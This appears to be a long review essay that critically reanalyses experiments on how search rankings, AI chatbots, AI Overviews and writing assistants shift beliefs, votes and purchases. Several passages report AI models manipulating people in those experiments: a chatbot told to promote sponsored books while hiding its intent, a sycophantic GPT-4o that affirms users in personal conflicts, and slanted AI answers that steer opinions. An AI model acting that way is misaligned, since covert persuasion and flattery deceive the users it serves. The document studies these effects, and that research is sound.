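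A chatbot instructed to be neutral can still shift people's opinions. On the topics that liberals usually favour, Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans toward the liberal position, and the liberal chatbot had no detectable further effect. Comparing only those two chatbots would hide this shift and suggest that liberal slant doesn't work. The neutral chatbot may have had an unintended slant, or people may have liked these policies better once they knew what they were.

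The same question applies to Wikipedia. Karell and colleagues say they don't consider any source unbiased, and chose Wikipedia because people use it to learn about history. The midpoint between the average opinions of people who read the liberal summaries and those who read the conservative ones is about 3.52. On average, readers of the default summaries were 0.05 or 0.06 points to the liberal side of it, and Wikipedia readers were about as far to the conservative side. That midpoint isn't necessarily neutral either, since one of the two slants may have been stronger. But the same data could support the headline that Wikipedia makes people more conservative than GPT-4o does.

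Researchers can avoid having to define a neutral answer by comparing two opposite slants directly, as several of the experiments allow. The difference between their effects shows how far whoever controls the answer could move people, but not whether today's default answers are steering anyone. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid even the term "political bias" for their models because it implies a departure from neutrality, which has no clear definition.

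### Questions with a right answer

Factual questions are a better test because researchers can check whether people's beliefs became more accurate. If they did, the change was at least partly learning, whichever side it favoured.

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 UK residents how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

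Researching a topic increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, by almost the same amount whether people used chatbots or search. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the benefit was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, concludes that chatbots left people better informed.

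That conclusion is sound for the average participant, but the evidence that the two tools are equal is weaker. The plausible range for the difference between them was −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues defined differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and they count the result as support for equivalence because the plausible range contains that band. The usual test instead requires the whole range to fit inside the band. On these figures, chatbots could be worse than search by about a third of the benefit of doing research, or better by half of it.

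Taylor and Richey found much the same with different questions in *AI chatbots and political learning*. In two nationally representative experiments, Americans learned about crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users.

In a separate study of 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with instructions to persuade people or to support whatever they already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference, and the researchers infer that even models with these instructions do not change people's views more than ordinary chatbots do. But they told the persuasive version to support a randomly chosen position, and their published analysis does not account for which position that was. If it persuaded half of the people to accept a statement and half to reject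 it, the effects would cancel out. The result therefore shows only that the instruction did not make people less accurate on average. The 10.6-point effect of instructed models in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues suggests that the chatbot may well have persuaded people.

After researching a topic, people knew more about it and also agreed more with progressive positions and less with conservative ones, again by about the same amount with chatbots and search. The facts they learned may have supported the progressive positions, or both tools may have given more prominence to progressive sources. The rise in accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, because people can learn true facts from a source that leaves out others.

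Accuracy can also fall, as it did in the earlier research on medical treatments when the search results leaned toward incorrect information. Karell and colleagues, citing Aslett and colleagues (2023), likewise warn that poor search results can reinforce misperceptions. The medical experiments show this influence without the need for a neutral page as a comparison, because relying on the results made people better or worse informed depending on what the results contained.

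### Telling learning from steering

Enke's experiment suggests how to separate the two, because he knew exactly what participants would have concluded from all of the information. Researchers could do something similar with a real issue by agreeing beforehand on a pool of relevant facts and arguments, ideally with help from people on both sides. One group would read the whole pool and another would read nothing. Two more groups would each read an accurate summary drawn from the pool, one slanted toward each side.

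Suppose that 50% of people who read nothing favour raw milk, compared with 40% of those who read the whole pool, 55% of those who read the favourable summary and 30% of those who read the hostile one. Learning from the full evidence lowers support by 10 points. Compared with reading nothing, the favourable summary raises support by only 5 points, but it leaves support 15 points higher than the full evidence would. The hostile summary lowers support by 20 points, but reading everything would have lowered it by 10 anyway. A study without the group that read everything would therefore underestimate how far the favourable summary steers readers and overestimate how far the hostile one does.

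Researchers could also check by showing readers the omitted material afterwards. If the figure for readers of the favourable summary then drops from 55% to about 40%, the omissions explain the gap. If it stays well above 40%, the order or wording of what they read first had its own effect. To isolate framing, researchers would give two groups the same facts in different words.

The factual questions should also cover what each summary left out. Someone who has read only about asthma and allergies may correctly report everything in the summary and still badly underestimate the risk of infection. The tests in the history experiments could not detect such an error, because the researchers chose only questions that every text answered.

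This design can measure how a summary influences readers, but it can't establish the right answer. The group that reads the whole pool shows where people end up when nobody has selected material for them, and people in that group may still judge the same facts differently. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the pool, and the two sides of a bitterly disputed issue may not agree on that.

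## Do people notice the slant, and do warnings protect them?

Readers can correct for selection only if they realise that someone has selected the material. Experimenters have often counted most participants, between 62% and 100%, as unaware that rankings were slanted. But they measured awareness in very different ways, and some methods would miss many people who had noticed.

### Hiding a slant by moving one result

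In the first San Diego experiment of 2015, 25% of the people who saw slanted rankings showed some awareness of the bias. In the second, the researchers swapped the fourth result with the 27th, which favoured the rival candidate, and 15% showed awareness. In the third, they swapped the third result with the 28th, and nobody did. Each swap, which they call a *mask*, still left five of the six results on the first page favouring the same candidate.

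Only 68 people saw slanted rankings in each experiment, so the three percentages represent 17, 10 and 0 people. The US national study used the same mask as the third experiment, and 120 of 1,400 people (8.6%) showed awareness. If the true rate in San Diego had also been 8.6%, the chance of finding nobody among 68 would have been only about 0.2%, so the two samples probably differed. The researchers point out that the online national sample was more familiar with the internet, and its members did about 15 searches a day compared with about 8 in San Diego.

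Masking also doesn't seem to determine how many people notice the slant. The published description of the 2017 rankings, which used a British election, mentions no mask, yet only 8.1% of people who saw no alert showed awareness of the slant. In Epstein and Li's experiment on artificial intelligence, 38.2% noticed it in the unmasked rankings. In India, 0.5% did (10 of 2,150 people). The topics, pages and participants all differed, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of masking. To isolate it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to masked and unmasked versions of the same rankings.

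Masking the slant may also reduce its influence. In the voice-assistant experiment by Epstein and colleagues, one answer favouring the rival seemed to weaken the effect when people heard six answers, but not when they heard four.

### What counts as noticing

Researchers studying search rankings avoided asking about bias directly, because a leading question can prompt people to report something they never saw. In 2017, Epstein and colleagues asked participants whether anything about the search results "bothered" them, and invited them to explain. They then searched the comments for words such as "biased", "skewed" or "pro-Cameron". The 2015 experiments used much the same method. It counted people as unaware if they noticed the slant but didn't mind it, left no comment or described it in other words, so the researchers treat their figures for awareness as a lower bound.

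The share of participants counted as aware of the bias may be far below the share who noticed it. In 2017, some participants saw a banner stating that their rankings favoured a particular candidate, but only 21.5% of them were counted as aware. Adding a mark beside every result raised this to just 23.4%. Some people may have ignored the alerts, or seen no point in reporting what the page had already told them. But if everyone who saw both the banner and the marks noticed the bias, the method detected only 23.4% of those who noticed. If it was equally sensitive without an alert, the 8.1% counted as aware in that group would mean that about 35% had noticed. This calculation is rough, but it shows why "92% unaware" is a poor estimate of how many people missed the slant.

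The method can also overcount. Its list of phrases includes "mostly negative", so it could count a complaint about the tone of the articles as awareness of their order.

Jakesch and colleagues instead asked participants whether the writing assistant's suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% noticed an imbalance when the suggestions supported their view, compared with 30% when the suggestions opposed it. The question is imprecise because one-sided suggestions can still seem reasonable. But both groups answered the same question, so the gap suggests that people notice a slant more readily when it goes against their views. *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, an experiment with news articles, similarly found that people rated articles that matched their politics as less biased.

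Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. About 34% of those who shared its view said yes, compared with about 20% of those who didn't. The researchers conclude that people were often unaware of its influence. That may be true of the posts, which changed considerably, but it is less clear for opinions, since the survey answers shifted by only 7 to 10 percentage points. If one person in ten changed sides, most of the people who denied any influence on their opinions were right. The shift could also reflect a small change in nearly everyone, and group averages can't distinguish the two.

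The same difficulty affects *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports that most participants were unaware of both the bias and its influence. Researchers can examine the suggestions to see whether they leaned one way, but the experiment cannot establish whether they influenced a particular person.

### Shoppers and sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues asked book shoppers whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. After using the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% said yes, compared with 14.6% after using the version also instructed to hide its intent. Most of those who noticed could also correctly name the promoted books. The headline detection rates count only people who did both, so they are lower, at 17.9% and 9.5%.

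On the search page, the combined rate was 2.9%, and people who reported bias were right about 24% of the time. These figures imply that about 12% reported steering, even though placing sponsored books first had no detectable effect on their choices. The persuasive chatbot therefore raised reports of steering by only about 10 percentage points, while raising the choice of sponsored books by nearly 39. This is stronger evidence than the ranking studies offer that people miss a slant.

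Even this question has limits as a measure of detection. Another group got an advance warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, yet its combined detection rate was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have counted labelled sponsorship as bias by the chatbot.

In the experiment with Amazon products, Wang and colleagues compared what shoppers found helpful with what had changed their ratings. In about 28% of cases, shoppers ranked the customer reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had moved their rating further. The reverse happened in only about 5% of cases. The researchers infer from this unplanned analysis that people underestimate how much the summaries influence them.

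But a source can be helpful without changing a rating. Suppose a shopper reads a negative summary and lowers her rating, then reads four reviews that confirm the summary. The reviews don't change her rating further, but she may reasonably find them more helpful than the summary because they gave her grounds to trust it. Asking shoppers how much each source changed their rating would better test whether they recognise its influence.

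### Do people who notice move further?

The researchers in the 2015 study reported that awareness of the bias seemed to enhance its effect. They suggested that people trust search rankings so much that they take a favourable ranking as confirmation that a candidate is better. In the US national study, VMP was 45.0% among people who showed awareness (confidence interval 32.4% to 57.6%) and 36.3% among the rest (32.6% to 40.1%), but these intervals overlap. In India, VMP was 33.3% among the ten people who noticed the bias. The published figures imply that this was a rise from three supporters to four.

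In the 2017 experiment without alerts, the gap was larger and statistically significant, at 67.9% against 36.8%. The next table converts the figures to percentage points, using starting numbers calculated from the confidence intervals.

| Experiment | People who showed awareness | Their change in points | Change among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national, 2015 | 120 | 22.5 | 18.2 |
| British election, no alert | 65 | 29.2 | 18.2 |
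| British election, banner | 172 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| British election, banner and marks | 187 | 7.0 | 6.4 |

Much of the 2017 gap comes from differences in people's initial choices. Before searching, 43% of those who noticed the slant chose the favoured candidate, compared with 50% of those who did not. After searching, the figures were 72% and 68%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The lower starting figure may help explain the result. People who prefer the other candidate have more reason to be bothered by the rankings, as the co-writing results suggest, and they are also the only people who can switch to the favoured one. Attentive readers may also be more likely both to notice the order and to absorb the arguments. The researchers did not randomly assign awareness, so these comparisons cannot show that noticing a slant makes it more persuasive.

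Epstein and colleagues conclude that noticing the slant reduces its effect only when people also see an alert. The figures for the banner alone are consistent with this conclusion, but those for the detailed alert are not.

### Alerts that name the favoured candidate

Randomly assigning people to receive an alert is a much better test of whether knowing about a slant protects them. Epstein and colleagues did this in their 2017 experiments, in which mostly American participants read about David Cameron and Ed Miliband. One version had no alert. Another had a banner with a caution symbol and the name of the candidate the rankings favoured, and the third added a mark beside each result to show whom it favoured. Each version showed slanted rankings to 800 people.

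| Alert | Moved toward favoured candidate | Moved away | Net change in points | VMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 182 | 29 | 19.1 | 39.0% |
| Banner | 120 | 32 | 11.0 | 22.1% |
| Banner and marks | 102 | 50 | 6.5 | 13.8% |

The banner reduced the shift by about two fifths, and the detailed alert reduced it by about two thirds. The detailed alert seems to have worked partly by changing what people read. They clicked more and read longer at the 16th result, where the marks showed that the pages began to favour the other candidate. This fits the evidence that rankings influence people mainly through exposure.

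The banner alone did not detectably change the pattern of clicks, yet it cut the shift by 8 points. People may have discounted what they read, or they may have guessed what the study was about. A banner announcing that the results favour Cameron makes the purpose fairly obvious, and someone who doesn't want to seem gullible can repeat their first answer. Epstein and colleagues suggest that some participants reacted against an attempt to influence them, which would explain why more people moved away from the favoured candidate under the detailed alert, but a demand effect could produce the same pattern.

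They also write that only alternating the results, so that each candidate gets every other place, eliminated the effect completely. But the alternating list was the experiment's control condition and had no ranking bias, so the absence of a ranking effect there is almost true by definition. Of the 400 people who saw it without an alert, 52 still switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron. That is 23%, close to the 26% who switched with slanted rankings, but the changes nearly cancelled out.

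Alternating the results between candidates would prevent one of them from filling the first page, but equal space would still misrepresent a question on which the evidence mostly supports one side.

### Labels on individual results

Wu and colleagues tested labels without a warning banner. Their participants all held strong views. Some saw a coloured label on each search result marking it as against, neutral or in favour. Others also saw highlights on the words that had led an automatic classifier to choose the label. Both versions led people to click on a wider range of viewpoints than a plain page did.

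The labels did not systematically change opinions, but the slanted rankings had no detectable effect on these participants either, so there was no detectable effect for the labels to prevent. The news experiment in *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* had the same problem. Warnings and annotations made readers more aware of bias, but with or without them, the article's slant had no detectable influence on attitudes.

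Both search experiments also depended on accurate labels. Epstein and colleagues had people rate the pages. Wu and colleagues used a classifier that scored 0.72 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, but they showed participants only results it had labelled correctly. A search engine in everyday use would sometimes label a page wrongly.

### Warnings that changed little

The warnings in the 2026 co-writing experiments did not reduce the shift in attitudes, whether participants saw them before or after writing. Mor Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped" when the team warned people that the AI would be, or had been, biased.

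*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as justified. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong reduced trust in it (*d* = 0.11 to 0.18), but did not reliably make people less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

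The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the title implies. The explicit warnings reduced people's confidence that they were right by a *d* of 0.08 or 0.09, only slightly less than some of the changes in trust. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 or more. Only one of the four comparisons for the two explicit warnings met that standard. The warnings clearly didn't do much, but a small benefit remains possible.

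In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book without labels or an advance warning, compared with 55.5% of those who received both. The difference was not statistically significant, but the published margins of error allow for a reduction of up to about 12 percentage points. Some shoppers may have read the labels and not cared, since a sponsored book can still be good. But learning the full purpose of the experiment put off about as many warned shoppers as unwarned ones.

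### Why some warnings work better

The 2017 alerts told people which way the rankings leaned, but the co-writing warnings, as Naaman describes them, said only that the AI was biased. A reader who knows only that a summary may be biased doesn't know whether to become more or less favourable to raw milk, or by how much. Epstein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ludolph and colleagues on vaccination searches, in which general warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless clear factual information accompanied them.

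DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran a better test in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, because they randomly assigned different warnings within one experiment. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants first read a general warning that AI systems can be biased, while others read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party. A stronger version of the party warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other side. GPT-4.1 then tried to change each participant's mind in three exchanges.

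Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the milder party warning (23% less persuasion) and 0.86 with the stronger one (28% less). Both party warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than the general one. People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so they don't seem to have ignored it.

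Naming the direction of a slant therefore seems to help people resist it, but most of the chatbot's influence remained. Salvi and colleagues' labels were also specific, identifying every promoted book, but they made little difference. The other information available to the user may matter as much as how specific the warning is. Someone who sees a detailed alert on a slanted list of search results can scroll down to pages on the other side. A shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label still depends on the same chatbot to describe the other books, and a writer who is warned still gets suggestions from only one side. This explanation is tentative because no experiment has compared a warning alone with a warning plus the missing arguments across these systems.

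Warnings that make a chatbot less persuasive do not always protect people. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot argued for the consensus among economists and was instructed to stay truthful. Among people who strongly held the mistaken belief, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger party warning. A good warning should increase people's resistance to slanted answers more than their resistance to accurate ones, and researchers cannot determine whether it does by testing it only on slanted answers.

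## Do the effects last, and do they occur in ordinary use?

An experimenter decides what participants see, makes sure they look at it and asks for their opinion a few minutes later, but nobody does this for people searching at home. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 parents are undecided about raw milk. Of these, 600 search for it, and 300 get a summary that favours it. If one in ten of those readers comes to favour raw milk, 30 parents have changed their minds by the evening. Over the next month, 20 of them forget what they read and become undecided again, and a doctor talks another five out of it. That leaves five parents, or 0.5% of the original 1,000.

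The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what must be true for a shift measured in the laboratory to matter across a population. Real answers have to lean mostly one way, because opposite slants cancel out. People have to see the answers and rely on them. The shift also has to last until people act on it, without other sources reversing it first.

Some decisions meet these conditions more easily than others. A shopper may buy within minutes, so even a shift that fades overnight can affect the purchase, and Expedia's randomised rankings did change which hotels real customers clicked on. A voter may search weeks before polling day and hear much more about the candidates afterwards, so a shift would have to last longer to affect the vote. But a brief shift could still affect a voter who looks up the candidates on the morning of the election.

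### Which questions get an AI answer, and does it take sides?

Xu and colleagues (not the team behind the raw-milk experiment) audited 55,393 trending queries and found AI Overviews on 13.7% of the results pages. The rate for politics was 7.5% (162 of 2,166 queries), which they consider consistent with Google's stated caution about sensitive topics. However, the rate for health, which is also sensitive, was 26.6%.

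Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found a much higher figure for politicians. They asked Google "What is the politician [name] known for?" about every member of the US Congress and the runner-up in each member's last election, and 93.8% of these queries produced an AI overview.

| Queries | Audit | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Trending, politics | Xu and colleagues | 7.5% |
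| Trending, all topics | Xu and colleagues | 13.7% |
| Trending, all topics | Grossman and colleagues | 8.1% |
| Sample of real users' queries | Grossman and colleagues | 51.5% |
| Questions about named politicians | Grossman and colleagues | 93.8% |

The two audits roughly agree about trending queries, so the gap probably comes from the kind of query. Trending queries are mostly names and short phrases, and fewer than 8% of those in the larger audit were questions. Google also seems to show fewer overviews for fresh news. Grossman and colleagues found them for 4.8% of queries that began trending within the past five days and 12.7% of older ones. A voter who searches for the name of a senator in today's headlines will usually get links, but will nearly always get a summary when asking what the senator is known for. The 7.5% figure therefore understates how often AI answers reach people with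 political questions.

It is harder to say whether those answers lean one way. Grossman and colleagues also entered 1,000 debate-style questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. Of the resulting overviews, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of the answers from Google's Gemini model when they queried it directly. This is decent evidence that overviews often take a stance on disputed questions.

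It is not evidence of a consistent political slant. One of the questions was whether immigration laws should be reformed, and people who want more immigration and people who want less could both welcome a yes. An overview that opens with a yes may also present both sides further down. To measure slant, researchers would have to score which side each answer favours and check whether the answers on many topics favour the same side. Xu and colleagues instead studied when overviews appear, how credible and accurate they are, and what they cost publishers.

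A single saved answer is also weak evidence of what most people saw. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice at the same moment, only about 66% of the sources cited in either overview appeared in both, compared with 78% for ordinary search results. Small edits to the query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", made the overviews' sources differ more. Overviews with less similar sources also had less similar wording. Two people who ask the same question may therefore read rather different summaries, and a slant in one may be absent from the other.

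### Fewer clicks, but no measure of belief

People can find out what a summary left out by opening the pages behind it. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested whether they do, with a field experiment on people's everyday searches. They recruited 1,065 US adults who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 people, chosen at random, the extension deleted every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. In each of the first two groups, more than 95% noticed no change or were unsure, so demand effects are unlikely.

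Agarwal and Sen released a first version in April and revised it in June. The table gives the earlier figures beside the revised ones, as the trade publication PPC Land reports them. "Outside clicks" are clicks on links to other websites, excluding advertisements.

| Searches that triggered an overview | April version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside clicks per search, overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
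| Outside clicks per search, overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Reduction in outside clicks | 38% | 39.8% |
| Increase in searches with no outside click | 33% | 34.5% |

The June version covers 68,089 searches instead of 70,132, from the same number of people. Dropping about 2,000 searches probably explains the small changes, and the conclusion is the same in both versions.

Overviews appeared for about 41% of searches in the revised data, so they removed about one in six outside clicks across all searches. When Google triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. Earlier industry estimates of the loss ranged from about 34% to 61%, but they compared different periods or different queries, so other factors could have affected them.

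The reduction came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page. Removing those raised outside clicks by 88%, while removing overviews lower down had no measurable effect. But Google decides where to place an overview, and may put it lower for queries where people would click anyway. Links inside the overviews made up for little of the loss, as Agarwal and Sen report that they attracted only about 8% of clicks.

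When an overview appeared, 73% of these searches ended with no outside click, compared with 54% when none did. So the overview stopped people from visiting another site in about 19 of every 100 searches, and in another 54 they would have stayed on the page anyway. Many of those 54 were presumably searches for simple facts, such as an opening time, where reading further would have added nothing.

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. None of these ratings differed detectably between people who had seen overviews and people who had not. This is some evidence that overviews do not save people a great deal of trouble. The two groups may still have differed in how well informed they were, because people can be satisfied with an answer that leaves out half the evidence.

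The outcomes that Agarwal and Sen registered in advance, in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, were clicks, scrolling, time on the page and opinions of the search itself. The experiment did not measure what participants concluded about the things they looked up. The results therefore show that people in ordinary use often stop at the summary, which could let a slanted summary go unchecked, but not that anyone adopted a summary's view.

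Researchers could test that with the same extension and a few more survey questions. They could leave overviews on disputed topics in place for one group, hide them for another, and ask both groups about those topics a month later. This would measure only the effect of Google's existing answers, slanted or not. To measure how a slanted answer affects users in ordinary use, researchers would have to replace the overview's text, which raises an ethical problem if the topic is somebody's health or vote.

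### What users decide for themselves

People searching at home also choose the search engine, the question and the links they open, while an experiment usually removes these choices. Many people in the AI Mode group left the study early, and others installed software that forced Google to show plain links. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower, on a five-point scale, than people with ordinary Google. The true difference may be larger, because the people who disliked AI Mode most had the most reason to leave.

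Users' wording also matters, as Leung and Urminsky's experiments with one-sided queries showed. But a slant that comes from users' own questions affects public opinion differently from one imposed on everyone. Suppose 100 parents ask about the benefits of raw milk, 100 ask about its dangers, and each gets the answer the question invites. Each group may become more certain, but the average opinion of all 200 barely moves. A company that favoured raw milk in every answer would move both groups in the same direction. Experiments that randomly assign the slant measure the effect of an imposed slant, but much of the one-sidedness in ordinary use may come from users' questions.

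### Three exposures in one sitting

Epstein and Robertson conceded in 2015 that their effect might fade, but thought that repetition might strengthen it. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested whether repetition strengthened the effect in three experiments with 1,488 US voters.

The search experiment took place in May 2016 with people who had not decided between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Of the 352 participants who saw slanted rankings, half searched once and half searched three times, answering the voting questions after each search. All three lists favoured the same candidate. Twenty of the 30 results were new in the second search, and ten were new in the third.

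The other two experiments, from 2024, used the Australian candidates Morrison and Shorten, whom the participants hardly knew. In one, participants read a simulated Twitter feed three times, each time with two negative news alerts about the same candidate among 14 posts. In the other, participants asked the simulated voice assistant two questions in each of three rounds.

The next table shows the share of people in the slanted groups who chose the favoured candidate, calculated from the counts that fit both the VMPs the paper reports and the published significance tests.

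| Experiment | Before | After one exposure | After two | After three | Final VMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Clinton and Trump | 47.7% | 54.5% | 57.4% | 58.5% | 22.6% |
| Twitter feed, Australians | 51.2% | 76.7% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 69.1% |
| Voice assistant, Australians | 46.2% | 79.6% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 98.6% |

The VMP of 98.6% means that support almost doubled, from 46% to 92%. But in both Australian experiments, as in the earlier one with the voice assistant, some of the statements must have been false. The Twitter alerts, for example, gave one group bad news about Morrison and the other group the same news about Shorten.

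Epstein and colleagues describe the effect of repetition as additive, but support for the favoured candidate rose by less with each exposure. The first exposure produced between 63% and 73% of the final shift, and the third added only 1 to 4 percentage points. In the voice-assistant experiment, four in five people already chose the favoured candidate after the first round, so support could not rise much further. Support could have risen much more in the search experiment, but a net two of the 176 people switched to the favoured candidate after the third search.

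The evidence that three searches shift votes more than one is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports a VMP of 11.5% in the group that searched once and 22.6% in the group that searched three times, a clear difference (*p* = 0.006). But that test treats each VMP as a share of 176 people. The net number of people who switched was 11 in the first group and 19 in the second, or 6.3 and 10.8 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. On the 11-point voting scale, the average shift was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.62 after one search and 0.60 after three. Within the group that searched three times, the average shift rose from 0.40 after the first search to 0.58 after the second and 0.60 after the third, so repetition probably had some effect, mostly from the second search.

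These results don't show whether the effects last for weeks or months. The three searches took about 7, 7 and 5 minutes on average, and the paper mentions no break between them, so the experiment is closer to one long session than to a month of occasional searches. Epstein and colleagues call this limitation especially important, writing that their findings give "no insights regarding how long the impacts of our manipulations will last".

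They go on to ask whether repetition could make up for fading. A little arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each exposure shifts support by *s* points, and a share *r* of any shift survives until the next exposure. After many exposures, the total settles at:

total shift = *s* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If a weekly search moves support by 4 points and half of the shift survives each week, support rises by 4 points, then 6, then 7, and levels off at 8. If only a tenth survives, it levels off at about 4.4. If the shifts were permanent, they would keep accumulating until nobody was left to persuade. The formula assumes that every exposure has the same effect, but gains shrank in the 2025 experiments, which suggests that real totals would be lower. A more serious gap is that these experiments did not measure *r*, the fraction of the shift that survives each week.

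### Weeks of other news

People also read and hear other things that can counter a slanted answer. The best evidence on how much this matters is indirect and comes from comparing experiments on different elections. In the 2015 ranking experiments, the effect was 18.6 points for Americans judging unfamiliar Australian candidates and 3.6 points for Indian voters in mid-campaign. In the Clinton and Trump experiment, it was 6 or 7 points after one search, among participants who rated their familiarity with both candidates at about eight out of ten. Prior knowledge may explain the smaller effects, though the experiments differed in many other ways.

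That concerns what people knew beforehand. None of these experiments measured the effect of what they heard afterwards.

Epstein and colleagues argue that competition protects voters less from slanted search rankings than from ordinary campaigning, because a rival candidate cannot change a search company's ranking. That is true of the ranking, but the rival can still reach the same voters through television, leaflets and volunteers. The argument is stronger when nobody knows the results are slanted, since a campaign is unlikely to spend money countering a slant it hasn't noticed. Epstein and colleagues also point out that several platforms could favor the same candidate at once, and their effects would then add up instead of cancelling out.

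### Did Google move votes in real elections?

Epstein has gone well beyond his experiments and said that Google's results moved millions of votes in the 2016 US presidential election. He based this claim on a monitoring project for which his team recruited 95 people before the election, 21 of them undecided, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. According to the Daily Herald, the team recorded these people's search results, and people on a crowdsourcing website then judged whether the results were biased.

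In a 2018 article for ProMarket, Epstein reported that, in an archive of 13,207 searches and the 98,044 web pages they linked to, Google's results favoured Clinton in all ten positions on the first page. He later wrote, in posts collected in AIBRT's *EPSTEIN TWEETSTORM August 20, 2019*, that Bing and Yahoo showed no such bias, and that Google's bias was enough to win Clinton between 2.6 and 10.4 million undecided voters.

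Epstein wrote those posts to correct Donald Trump, who had tweeted that Google "manipulated" up to 16 million votes. Epstein replied that the number was wrong and that he had never said Google manipulated the election deliberately. That denial is hard to reconcile with his 2023 Senate testimony, published by AIBRT, in which he said that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton "using subliminal techniques". He also warned that, without monitoring, Google alone could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in 2024.

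The recordings show what 95 people saw but not how anyone voted, so the vote totals must come from a further calculation. PolitiFact asked Epstein for his formula and assumptions and received no answer. In testimony quoted in The Daily Signal's *4 Things to Know About Trump’s New Voter Fraud Claim*, he explained the width of the range by saying that 2.6 million is a "rock-bottom minimum" and that the true figure depends on how aggressively Google used rankings, search suggestions, answer boxes and other techniques. In both the 2016 and the 2024 ranges, the highest figure is about four times the lowest, which suggests that the ranges reflect an assumption about Google's conduct rather than the uncertainty from observing only 95 people.

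His own experiment with Clinton and Trump allows a rough check. About 137 million people voted in 2016. If 10% of them were undecided, as in the example from the 2015 paper, there were about 14 million undecided voters. A shift of 10.8 points, the result after three searches, would move about 1.5 million of them, and the shift after one search would move about 0.9 million. Both figures are below the supposed minimum of 2.6 million, even though they assume that every undecided voter searched for the candidates, that Google's results were as lopsided as the experiment's, and that the effect lasted until election day. The minimum could still be right, since more people may have been undecided at some point in the preceding months and dozens of searches might have a larger effect than three, but it depends on generous assumptions.

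Google rejected the claim. Android Central's *Trump accuses Google of 'manipulating' millions of votes in 2016 election* quotes a spokesperson as saying that "we have never re-ranked or altered search results to manipulate political sentiment". This denies only deliberate manipulation. Epstein replies, correctly, that a lopsided ranking affects voters whether or not anybody planned it.

Independent experts told PolitiFact that the paper had too many flaws and unexplained assumptions to support a claim like Trump's, and others told Business Insider that Epstein had made "weird methodological choices". Clinton dismissed the study as based on 21 undecided voters. Her objection is weaker than it sounds, because the project used these people to collect search results, not to measure persuasion. But 95 volunteers are a small sample for describing what a whole country saw.

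Interpreting the results also requires a baseline. If most news coverage in 2016 was more critical of Trump than of Clinton, an engine that just ranked popular news pages would show results that raters called pro-Clinton. The comparison with Bing and Yahoo is sensible because all three engines draw on the same web. It would be convincing if the same people had typed the same queries into each engine. Otherwise, the difference could come from who used which engine and what they asked.

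Epstein also testified that Google turned off the political bias in its results on the day three senators wrote to its chief executive. If the results did change that day, the timing is suggestive. But search results also change with the news and with what people search for, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes.

His broadest claim, in the ProMarket article, is that Google has likely been determining the outcomes of "upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. He cites experiments with more than 10,000 people from 39 countries, which measured how people respond to rankings that the researchers had slanted. To support the claim about elections, one would also have to know, for each country, whether Google's real rankings favoured a candidate, whether that candidate won, and whether the margin was smaller than the rankings could have produced.

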